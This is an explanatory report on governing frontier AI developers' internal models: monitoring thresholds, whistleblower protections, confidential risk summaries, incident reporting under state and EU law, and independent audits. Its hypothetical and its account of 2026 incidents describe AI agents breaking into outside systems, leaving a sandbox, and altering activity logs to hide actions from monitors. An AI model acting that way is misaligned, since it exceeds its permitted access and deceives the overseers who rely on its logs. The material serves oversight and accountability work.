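| Changes to the training code that a human expert reviewed | 97% | Below 95% | Head of research | Unreviewed changes stay out of the next training run |

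Based on these figures, D has crossed two of its three thresholds. The chief risk officer should inform the board within five days, without waiting for its next meeting.

The threshold for planted actions has to allow for chance. If the two safeguards failed independently, they would both miss about 2.5 of every 1,000 actions on average, and D would exceed 5 by chance in about 4 percent of months. If they shared a weakness that raised the average to 11.6, D would stay at or below 5 in only about 3 percent of months. A threshold of 5 therefore gives a false alarm about once every two years and nearly always detects the shared weakness. A threshold of 2 would give a false alarm in almost half of all months, and managers would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

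The restrictions should start automatically and stay in place unless the board lifts them and records its reasons. If crossing a threshold only led to a meeting, the people responsible for a release could argue that this month was unusual. They might be right, but they should have to persuade the board before it lifts the restrictions.

Managers may also try to improve a figure without improving safety. The head of monitoring could plant actions that are easy to catch, so the risk function should choose which actions to plant, and internal audit should sometimes check the count. Even when all three figures are good, the board could miss a danger that none of them measures. It should therefore ask the chief risk officer at each meeting which serious risks D has no figure for, and hear what employees have reported through other channels.

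### When managers do not pass on a warning

Suppose the head of monitoring decides that the 12 misses were a fluke and tells nobody. The engineer can go over the manager's head, but may fear being fired. California and Illinois have rules for this situation.

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, prohibits a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate, and needs only reasonable cause to believe the information is true. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

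Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. It must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone the employee has accused. This gives D's engineer a route to the board that bypasses the head of monitoring.

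Illinois will require the same process from 1 January 2027. California's SB 53 already contains it in almost the same words, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an improvement on California. The Illinois General Assembly's text does add two things. Covered employees can report to the state's emergency management agency as well as to the Attorney General, and the state's general whistleblower law now protects any employee who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith. New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions.

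Protection in California depends on who reports and what they report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, goes through the gaps, which would affect people at D as follows:

| Person at D | Report | Protection in California |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who tests the monitor | Tells the Attorney General that D broke its safety framework | Yes |
| Salesperson who sees the same figures | Tells the Attorney General that D broke its safety framework | Yes, under general labour law |
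| Salesperson | Tells the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Probably not |
| Contractor who tests the monitor | Either of these reports | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee |
| Engineer | Tells a journalist | No explicit protection |

The uncertainty comes partly from the definition of a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition might cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. The exclusion of contractors is a larger gap, because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections before it passed.

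The definition of catastrophic risk may also discourage employees from reporting. A failure that an employee expects to kill 49 people falls below the threshold, but nobody can estimate deaths from a new kind of failure that precisely. By contrast, LawAI points out that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person. D's engineer would be safer reporting that D broke its framework, which doesn't require estimating deaths.

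The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, an amount D earns in less than three minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost D much more, but the employee would have to bring it, probably while out of work. An employee can use the anonymous process in good faith, but the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who is sincere but has weak evidence could therefore be unprotected if the company works out who they are. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company to try to identify them, and it could do so quickly if only six people knew about the test.

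D can fix much of this itself. It could open the process to all staff and contractors, promise in their contracts not to trace or punish anyone who uses it honestly, and have internal audit run it instead of the legal department, whose duty is to protect D. It also needs a mailbox where anonymous reporters can receive the monthly updates and answer questions.

A report to the state may still achieve little. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Reporting inside the company may therefore be the quicker way to stop a model, if the directors read the reports they receive.

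### Private reports on internal use

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential "summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing.

The law does not specify what a summary must contain, how long it must be or whether it must include bad results. Cal OES has a secure portal for the summaries, but its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes the duty and gives no guidance on the contents. The word "any" is also a weakness, because a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. A developer's safety framework must describe how it assesses these risks, but the developer decides how often to assess them.

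Once a summary arrives, the office must limit access to staff who need the information. SB 53 expressly requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not the summaries, so the summaries could go unread even though they contain the most sensitive information California collects about AI. The law also expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports, but not summaries, to the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

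Three months is also a long gap between summaries. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If D gave its staff a new model the day after sending a summary, California might not hear of it for three months.

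*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes a report every 90 days or after any significant change in internal use, whichever comes first. A significant change is hard to define. One option is to count anything that undermines the company's latest argument that its internal use is safe. Under that rule, D would have to report the 12 missed actions at once, while a quarter without changes would need only a short confirmation. The company would still decide whether its own argument had failed, so D should connect the rule to the thresholds it has already given its board.

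### What to tell the state

The same paper sorts useful information about internal models into four categories. It counts a model as internal if the model does important work on the developer's research or infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. D's summary would therefore have to cover its public model if D's engineers let that model edit training code.

*Capabilities* include how far the internal model is ahead of the public one, how well it scores on tests of AI research, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to AI research. Reporting them gives a regulator early notice of dangerous abilities and of how fast AI is speeding up AI research. But it could reveal the company's plans, and competitors who learn that the company has shifted computing power to internal research may rush to do the same. The paper suggests general or normalised figures for the public and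 more detail for regulators.

*Usage* covers the tasks that models do, how long they work unsupervised, and how much of their work an expert reviews. A regulator needs this information to judge how bad an accident could be, because an agent that writes training data unsupervised for days can do much more damage than one that drafts emails. Reporting it could expose the company's working methods and attract criticism, but fear of criticism is a poor reason to withhold it from a regulator, whose job includes asking about risky uses.

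*Safeguards* are the hardest to disclose safely. Describing a monitor's weaknesses would help outsiders suggest repairs, but it would also help an attacker, or help a model avoid detection. Outside scrutiny can be worth the risk under controlled conditions. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security found several new weaknesses. The paper distinguishes safeguards from training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe without revealing how to bypass a control.

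*Governance* covers which uses are forbidden, who has access, and how the company responds to warning signs. A regulator can use this information to see whether a few people control a very powerful system. But a company may investigate itself less thoroughly if it has to report whatever it finds, and developers may point to a competitor's weaker rules to justify their own.

If a company will not disclose everything, the paper would start with four items: the behaviours it watches for and its planned responses, the gap in ability between internal and public models, the safeguards on internal models, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. These are sensible priorities, but a company could list its safeguards truthfully without revealing that they fail. D should add test results. Its summary for the first quarter of 2027 might look like this:

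| Subject | Confidential summary for the state | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The internal model completes 70% of our research tasks without help, against 45% for the public model. It is also much better at finding software flaws. | The internal model is much better at research and at finding software flaws. |
| Usage | Agents carry out 10 million runs a month, some lasting 20 hours without a person. Experts reviewed 97% of changes to training code. | The main uses, the longest unsupervised runs and the 97% figure |
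| Safeguards | In February the monitor scored 99.6% of runs. Both safeguards missed 12 of 1,000 planted actions because neither can read one type of file. The model has had no write access to our code since 20 February. | The same figures and the restriction, with a notice that we have withheld the cause |
| Governance | 900 staff have access. The board reviewed the failure on 24 February. One anonymous report about it remains open. | Who can stop the model, and the date of the board's review |
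| Overall risk | We now put the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by the model over the next year between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100. Our last estimate was between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. | The same |

This would fit on two pages. An official could compare it with the next summary and ask why a figure had changed.

But the official could not easily check it. The paper acknowledges this but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use later. That is too optimistic, because the record deters a company only if someone is likely to compare it with the facts.

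*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November for mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and for more transparency about AI that automates AI research. These are proposals, and D still has to send its summaries under the present law.

In the meantime, D's own staff are best able to check a summary. Before D sends it, internal audit could compare its figures with the underlying records, and D could show the safeguards section to the engineers who ran the tests. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with no exception for confidential documents. If D left the 12 missed actions out of its summary and called the safeguards reliable, the engineer who found the missed actions could report a violation to the Attorney General. The engineer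 would have legal protection and would not have to estimate how many people might die.

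## Reporting incidents

Developers must also report certain events within hours or days, because a quarterly summary would come too late for an accident that is still going on. American and European lawmakers chose different events, so a developer may have to report a break-in to EU authorities but not to California authorities.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Illinois copied the definition, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reproduces, and New York's is very similar:

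- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

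Under this definition, deception is the only kind of incident that can count before serious harm has occurred. If a thief copied D's most capable model, D would have nothing to report until someone got hurt. Yet the text archived by AGORA states that the purpose of the duty is to inform the authorities promptly of ongoing and emerging risks.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

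| Event | Critical safety incident under SB 53? | Serious incident under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies model weights, and nobody gets hurt | No | Yes |
| An agent breaks into another company's system and makes no attempt to hide it | No, unless it causes injury or catastrophic damage | Probably |
| A person dies after following a chatbot's medical advice | Probably not, because the developer did not lose control | Yes, if the advice contributed |
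| A model hides its actions from the developer's monitor during ordinary work, with no outside harm | Yes, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably not |
| A filter stops an agent from breaking into another company's system | No | No |

The European list is broader, but its limits are vague. Latham & Watkins point out that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on incidents with high-risk systems, but the guidance does not cover the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

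### Deadlines, recipients and contents

| Regime | Deadline | Recipient | Published later |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly report from 2028 |
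| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority | Anonymised yearly report from 2029, with suggested changes to the law |
| EU Code | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No yearly report required |

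California's 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose an agent has just shut down a hospital's computers, and patients will be in danger by the evening. Because no patient has been harmed yet, the event may not meet the definition unless the agent also deceived its developer. The developer should still call the hospital and the police.

A Californian report needs only four things, according to Counsel Stack: the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more but does not have to.

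The European report is much more detailed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it covers the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the company's response and the root cause. The company must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a company must report what it knows by the deadline, even if its investigation is incomplete.

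Before Californian officials share an incident report with other parts of government, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The public sees only the yearly report, and with so few large developers, it may be hard to keep companies anonymous in it. If officials receive only one incident report in a year, any useful description of it will identify the company to people who follow the news, and those people will learn very little from a description vague enough to protect the company.

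SB 53 does not require the developer to tell victims about an incident. Victims can report it to Cal OES through the same portal developers use, but the office does not have to review reports from the public.

### A break-in on a Monday morning

Suppose D's internal model maintains the code behind its public service, so D treats the EU rules as applying to the model. On Monday 8 March 2027, one of its agents is updating that code.

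- **09:10.** The agent enters the computer system of a warehouse company in Rotterdam without permission.
- **09:50.** D's monitor flags the run.
- **10:15.** The engineer on duty reads the transcript and suspends the model.
- **11:30.** Staff confirm that the system is real and not part of a test. They call the warehouse company and order everyone to keep all logs.
- **17:00.** Investigators discover that the agent altered its own activity log, which hid some of its actions from the monitor.

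The European reporting period starts at 11:30, when D knows that its model was involved. An unauthorised entry by an agent is probably a serious cybersecurity breach, so D has five days to report it.

At 11:30 D has nothing to report in the United States, because the break-in has injured nobody and caused little damage. The altered log changes this, because the agent deceived D during ordinary work and D's estimate of catastrophic risk depends on a monitor that reads those logs. D could argue that one altered log does not show a "materially" greater risk, but D has good reason to believe that it does.

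| Regime | Reportable? | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably, because of the altered log | Monday 17:00 | Tuesday 23 March |
| New York | Probably, for the same reason | Monday 17:00, to be safe | Thursday 11 March, 17:00 |
| Illinois | Probably, for the same reason | Monday 17:00 | Thursday 11 March, 17:00 |
| EU Code | Probably, because of the break-in | Monday 11:30 | Saturday 13 March |

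D might as well send all four reports on Thursday. Holding back the Californian report for another twelve days would gain D nothing and would look bad later.

After 24 hours, D can honestly write very little:

> On Monday at 09:10 one of our agents entered another company's system without permission. We suspended the model at 10:15 and told the company at 11:30. The agent also altered its activity log. We do not yet know what it read or whether other agents have done the same.

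D should not write that this was an isolated case or that the agent took no data, since nobody has had time to find out. By 72 hours it knows more:

> The agent read 340 delivery records. We have found no changes to them. We have searched a third of our agent runs since 1 January and found one earlier attempt, which failed. We are unsure whether the altered log meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident, and are reporting it in case it does.

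After 15 days D should be able to explain the failure of its controls, though perhaps not the agent's behaviour:

> We have now searched every run since 1 January and found two earlier attempts, both unsuccessful. The monitor missed some actions because it relied on a log that the agent could edit. Agents can no longer edit it. We still do not know why this agent concealed what it did.

### The incidents of 2026

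An incident tested the rules in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI's security team received an alert about the company's own agents on 19 July and connected them to the break-in the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public that its models had left a test of their hacking skills and entered the platform. Hugging Face had therefore detected, stopped and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible.

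OpenAI's account grew as its investigation went on. Its 21 July statement (OpenAI, 2026) covered only Hugging Face. A week later, the company added that its models had used accounts on four other services. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that an internal team had noticed in late May that agents had forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the team's discovery was.

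Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies had told the European Commission before they told the public. If the five-day period began on 20 July, OpenAI met it easily. The signs in May could not have started that period, because the break-in was still more than six weeks away, and none of these regimes required OpenAI to report warning signs of that kind.

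Another case came to light in September. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents had posted about 18,000 messages on a German website they were only allowed to read. The Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI by 7 September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

California did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. A deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The office later added that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The Attorney General has announced an investigation of the break-in.

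The office's conclusion is open to question. The break-in injured nobody, so it could count only as deception of the developer. The law excludes tests designed to elicit such deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. Mission Local reports that METR's investigation found agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The office could still argue that this did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk, but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

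Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Commission's technology chief announced in October that its first requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

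On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies".

The outcome of any case may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers think this covers both incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its models involved, if it was already offering the model in Europe. If the Commission loses the argument over the exemption, its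 powers will be weakest over internal models, which outsiders know least about.

### Near misses, lawyers and sorting

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, often because a safeguard worked. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires developers to report a near miss on its own, but a serious incident report under the Code should include data on related near misses.

Suppose D's agents try to enter outside systems ten times a month, and its two safeguards together miss 1.16 percent of attempts, as in the earlier example of a shared weakness. D would average about 120 attempts and 1.4 break-ins a year. If a new model doubled the number of attempts, a regulator that receives reports only of break-ins could take years to notice that D had become twice as dangerous. Break-ins would rise to an average of 2.8 a year, but a company that averages 1.4 will have three or more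 in about one year in six by chance. The increase in attempts from 120 to 240 would be unmistakable.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that the Hugging Face break-in would have been reportable under SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 covered failures of control that demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm, even if no harm followed. In December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The lower threshold would not by itself have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable, because it caused no casualties. The more important part of Bauer-Kahan's bill would require companies to disclose incidents of that type.

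Lawyers can delay a report even when the definition is clear. California gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and the company's lawyers could argue that discovery happens only once they decide that the incident meets the definition. Illinois makes this harder by starting the reporting period when the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

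Lawyers may also discourage investigators from writing down their findings. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found in 2023 that lawyers who direct the response to a data breach often do this, in case the victims later use the written conclusions in court. The lawyers' caution is reasonable, because a hasty report may be wrong and SB 53 penalises false statements. But the law's good-faith exemption lets D report early if it clearly marks what it does not know.

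Officials then have to decide which reports to handle first. California's four required items are a poor basis for this because they leave out whether the danger is continuing, who is affected and whether other developers use the same faulty software.

Requiring reports of every near miss could make this worse. If D's monitor raised a false alarm on 0.1 percent of 10 million monthly runs, it would produce 10,000 false alarms a month. D could instead report each actual entry into an outside system within 72 hours, describe near misses that reveal a new weakness within a month, and give only a count of the other near misses.

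### What aviation offers in return for candour

Airlines faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

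The US Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected the reports since 1976. It removes identifying details, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and pilots lose it if they have committed another violation in the past five years. By giving up some penalties, the FAA learns about mistakes it would otherwise never have heard of.

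The arrangement would need changes to work for AI. The FAA can threaten a pilot's career, but SB 53's penalties fall on companies. An engineer at D has more to fear from D than from the state, so immunity from the state would do little without protection from D. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but anonymity would be weaker in AI because a report about an unusual AI model might identify the company.

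Companies would want a different kind of immunity. Reporting a near miss may reveal an offence, even though the near miss itself is not usually one. Suppose D reports that a filter stopped an agent which the monitor had failed to score. The report might help prove that D broke its framework's promise to monitor 99.9 percent of runs, which could lead to a fine of up to $1 million. California could agree not to use a near-miss report as evidence for such a fine if D filed it promptly and had not hidden the failure or caused it deliberately. The state would risk little revenue and might learn of a weakness that several developers share.

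A body without enforcement powers should receive these reports, as NASA receives reports from pilots. The body could publish the weakness and the repair without naming the company. Reports of actual harm would still go to the regulator, with no immunity, so D would gain no protection for the break-in in Rotterdam.

The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both came forward and may now be the first companies to face formal investigations. Aviation's rules likewise give no immunity once an accident has happened. But other developers are watching, and KQED notes that the silence of companies such as Google DeepMind and xAI in July did not prove they had no similar incidents. If the Commission does impose fines, it could encourage others to report by reducing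 the fines for prompt disclosure and publishing the size of the reduction.

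## Commissioning an independent assessment

After the break-in in Rotterdam, D's board wants an outsider to check how well the company monitors its internal agents. D first has to decide what the assessor will examine, against which criteria, with what access and for how long, and what kind of conclusion to expect, and each choice limits the later ones.

### What to examine, and against which criteria

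D could ask for an assessment of a model, a system, a single control or the company itself.

| Object | Question for D | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The internal model | Can it break into other companies' systems? | Whether D's safeguards would stop it |
| The system | Can an agent with its usual tools get past the filter and the monitor? | Whether staff also run the model elsewhere, without those safeguards |
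| One control | Does the monitor score at least 99.9 percent of runs within 24 hours? | Whether anyone acts on its alarms |
| The company | Who can stop the model, and do they stop it when D crosses a threshold? | Whether a particular safeguard has a technical flaw |

The board's question concerns a control, so D should have the assessor begin with the monitor and then follow some of its alarms to see how staff responded. This narrow assessment is cheaper than a general review and can reach a firmer conclusion. D will eventually need a general review as well, to cover any agents that staff run without the monitor. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged regular assessments of a whole company more promising than a check on each model at release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot of this approach at four companies. D never releases its most capable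 model, so a check at release would never cover it.

The criteria can come from D's own framework, a law, an outside standard or the assessor's view of good practice. D's framework is the easiest to use because it contains numbers, but D chose those numbers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures instead of only validating the ones a company has picked. At D, the assessor should at least decide which bad transcripts to plant.

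Some claims may not be ready for an audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to an "audit" of whether D's model has dangerous goals, but a much weaker one to an audit of how many runs the monitor scored. D should commission these assessments separately and present the one about the model's goals as expert opinion.

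### Access, time and the level of assurance

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR made a short, preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research (METR, 2026). METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of the work, and METR approved the final text. An assessment like this can reveal a surprising ability, but it offers little protection if the company gives wrong answers.

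Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is.

| Level | Main access | Time and estimated cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Use of several versions of a model through an ordinary interface; its written reasoning; a few internal documents and interviews | Typically a few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice |
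| AAL-2, moderate | Deeper access to models; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; detailed computing accounts; authority to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated fraud that corrupts the auditor's own monitoring |
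| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems | Wholly new methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers |

Each higher level depends less on the auditor trusting the company. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the tested model is the one in use, but still assumes that nobody is lying. An AAL-3 auditor watches major training runs and releases as they happen. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company is determined to cheat and has ample funds to do so. The paper borrows the idea from arms control and suggests that such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China.

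Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

An AAL-1 assessment would not answer the board's question, because an auditor who can only send prompts to D's model can't see whether D's servers pass every agent run to the monitor. D could supply a policy and a diagram, but the auditor couldn't verify them. AAL-2 is the first level that includes computing records. It would cost D perhaps $1 million, or about four hours' revenue, so money is not a serious obstacle. D may find it harder to recruit a qualified auditor and to agree on who can see its logs.

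Readers may take even an AAL-1 audit as approval of the whole company, so the auditor's conclusion should contain its own limits. After an AAL-2 audit in May 2027, D's might read:

> We compared D's complete job list for April 2027 with the monitor's logs. The monitor scored 99.93 percent of the listed runs within 24 hours, which meets D's published threshold. We did not test whether D runs agents on computers outside this list. Our conclusion no longer applies if D changes its scheduling or logging software.

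This shows readers which period the auditor examined, what the auditor accepted without verifying, and when to stop relying on the result.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois law requires a yearly compliance audit from 2028 and settles some of these choices for it. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and no financial ties to the company, and works from unredacted material. The company then publishes the auditor's report with redactions.

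D will probably hire a mixed team to meet the competence rule. An accountant can confirm that D published its monitoring figure every month and that the figure matches the records, but judging whether 500 planted transcripts resemble real misbehaviour requires someone who knows how AI agents fail.

An auditor with access to unredacted material can judge whether D had good reason to withhold information about its monitor's blind spots. The published audit report will have redactions of its own, so the auditor should comment on those too. D could ask its auditor to follow METR's method. When METR reviews one of Anthropic's reports, it describes what the company removed and assesses whether the stated reason is accurate, whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs that reason, and whether any removed passage matters to METR's own disagreements. In the audit report, the auditor should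 also go through D's promises one by one, give the evidence for each, and identify any that are too vague to check.

As with internal audit, a yearly review works better for governance than for software that changes quickly. Brundage and colleagues would add a review after a major release or incident, and automatic checks on whatever changes fastest. D would have to arrange these itself.

### Following a framework and being safe

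A compliance audit determines whether a company did what it promised. Suppose the first Illinois audit finds that D kept every promise in its framework. D's monitor scored 99.95 percent of runs on time and caught 86 percent of the planted transcripts, just above the 85 percent D had promised.

D's agents could be dangerous even if D complies with its framework. The monitor misses about one bad transcript in seven, and a compliance auditor has no reason to ask how much damage an agent could do in a run that the monitor misjudged. D could also break its framework without putting anyone in danger, for example by publishing one monthly figure two days late.

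To judge whether D's systems are safe, an assessor would have to examine the argument in D's risk report. This means asking how likely a catastrophe is, how much of that risk the safeguards would remove, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can help answer the first two questions, but the third also requires somebody to decide how much risk is too much. The state laws leave that decision to the companies.

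D should therefore ask for separate conclusions on compliance and on risk, and keep them separate in public statements. D could accurately say "An independent auditor found that we followed our framework in 2028", but "An independent auditor has confirmed that our AI is safe" would be inaccurate and might count as a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

### What a certificate adds

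Business customers often ask for a certificate instead of an audit report. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company organises its management of AI. SOC 2 is an American accounting standard for reports on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, matters such as privacy and availability. AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which links certification to insurance.

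| Standard | What the reviewer examines | What D would learn about its internal agents |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews | Whether D has a working process for managing their risks |
| SOC 2 | The design of controls at one date (Type 1), or how they worked over several months (Type 2) | Whether controls such as access limits and logging worked as described |
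| AIUC-1 | Safeguards around an agent, with technical tests of how it behaves | How well an agent resists attack and misuse, if D includes internal agents |

ISO/IEC 42001 does not limit a model's capabilities or set a minimum detection rate for a monitor. D could earn the certificate with a monitor that catches 60 percent of bad transcripts, as long as D had assessed the risk, assigned responsibility and followed its own process. The company also defines the scope, so D could have its public service certified and leave out the internal model. Customers should check the scope before relying on the certificate.

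SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other for a company that sells agents. SOC 2 deals with the security of the company's systems, and AIUC-1 deals with what the agent does when someone tries to misuse it. A SOC 2 Type 2 report is the closest of these products to what D's board wants, because its auditor tests records from a whole period. But SOC 2 grew out of concern for customers' data, so an accountant following it would normally ask whether an outsider could read the logs, and might not ask whether an agent could rewrite them.

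These standards can help D sell its public model and may expose sloppy management. They are a poor substitute for testing the monitor, and none of them establishes that the risk of a catastrophe is low.

### How many runs to check

An auditor who can't examine every agent run can check a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of all runs went unmonitored. The chance that *n* randomly chosen runs were all monitored is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest share that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, the auditor sets this chance at 5 percent:

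(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true share were larger than 3/*n*, a clean sample would turn up less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound. With D's 10 million runs a month, it works out as follows:

| Runs checked, all monitored | Upper bound on the unmonitored share | Unmonitored runs a month that D could still have |
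|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

There could be 100,000 failures a month even if a check of 300 runs finds none. In the earlier example, D's actual gap was 40,000 runs, or 0.4 percent. A sample of 300 would miss a gap of that size about 30 percent of the time, and a sample of 1,000 less than 2 percent of the time.

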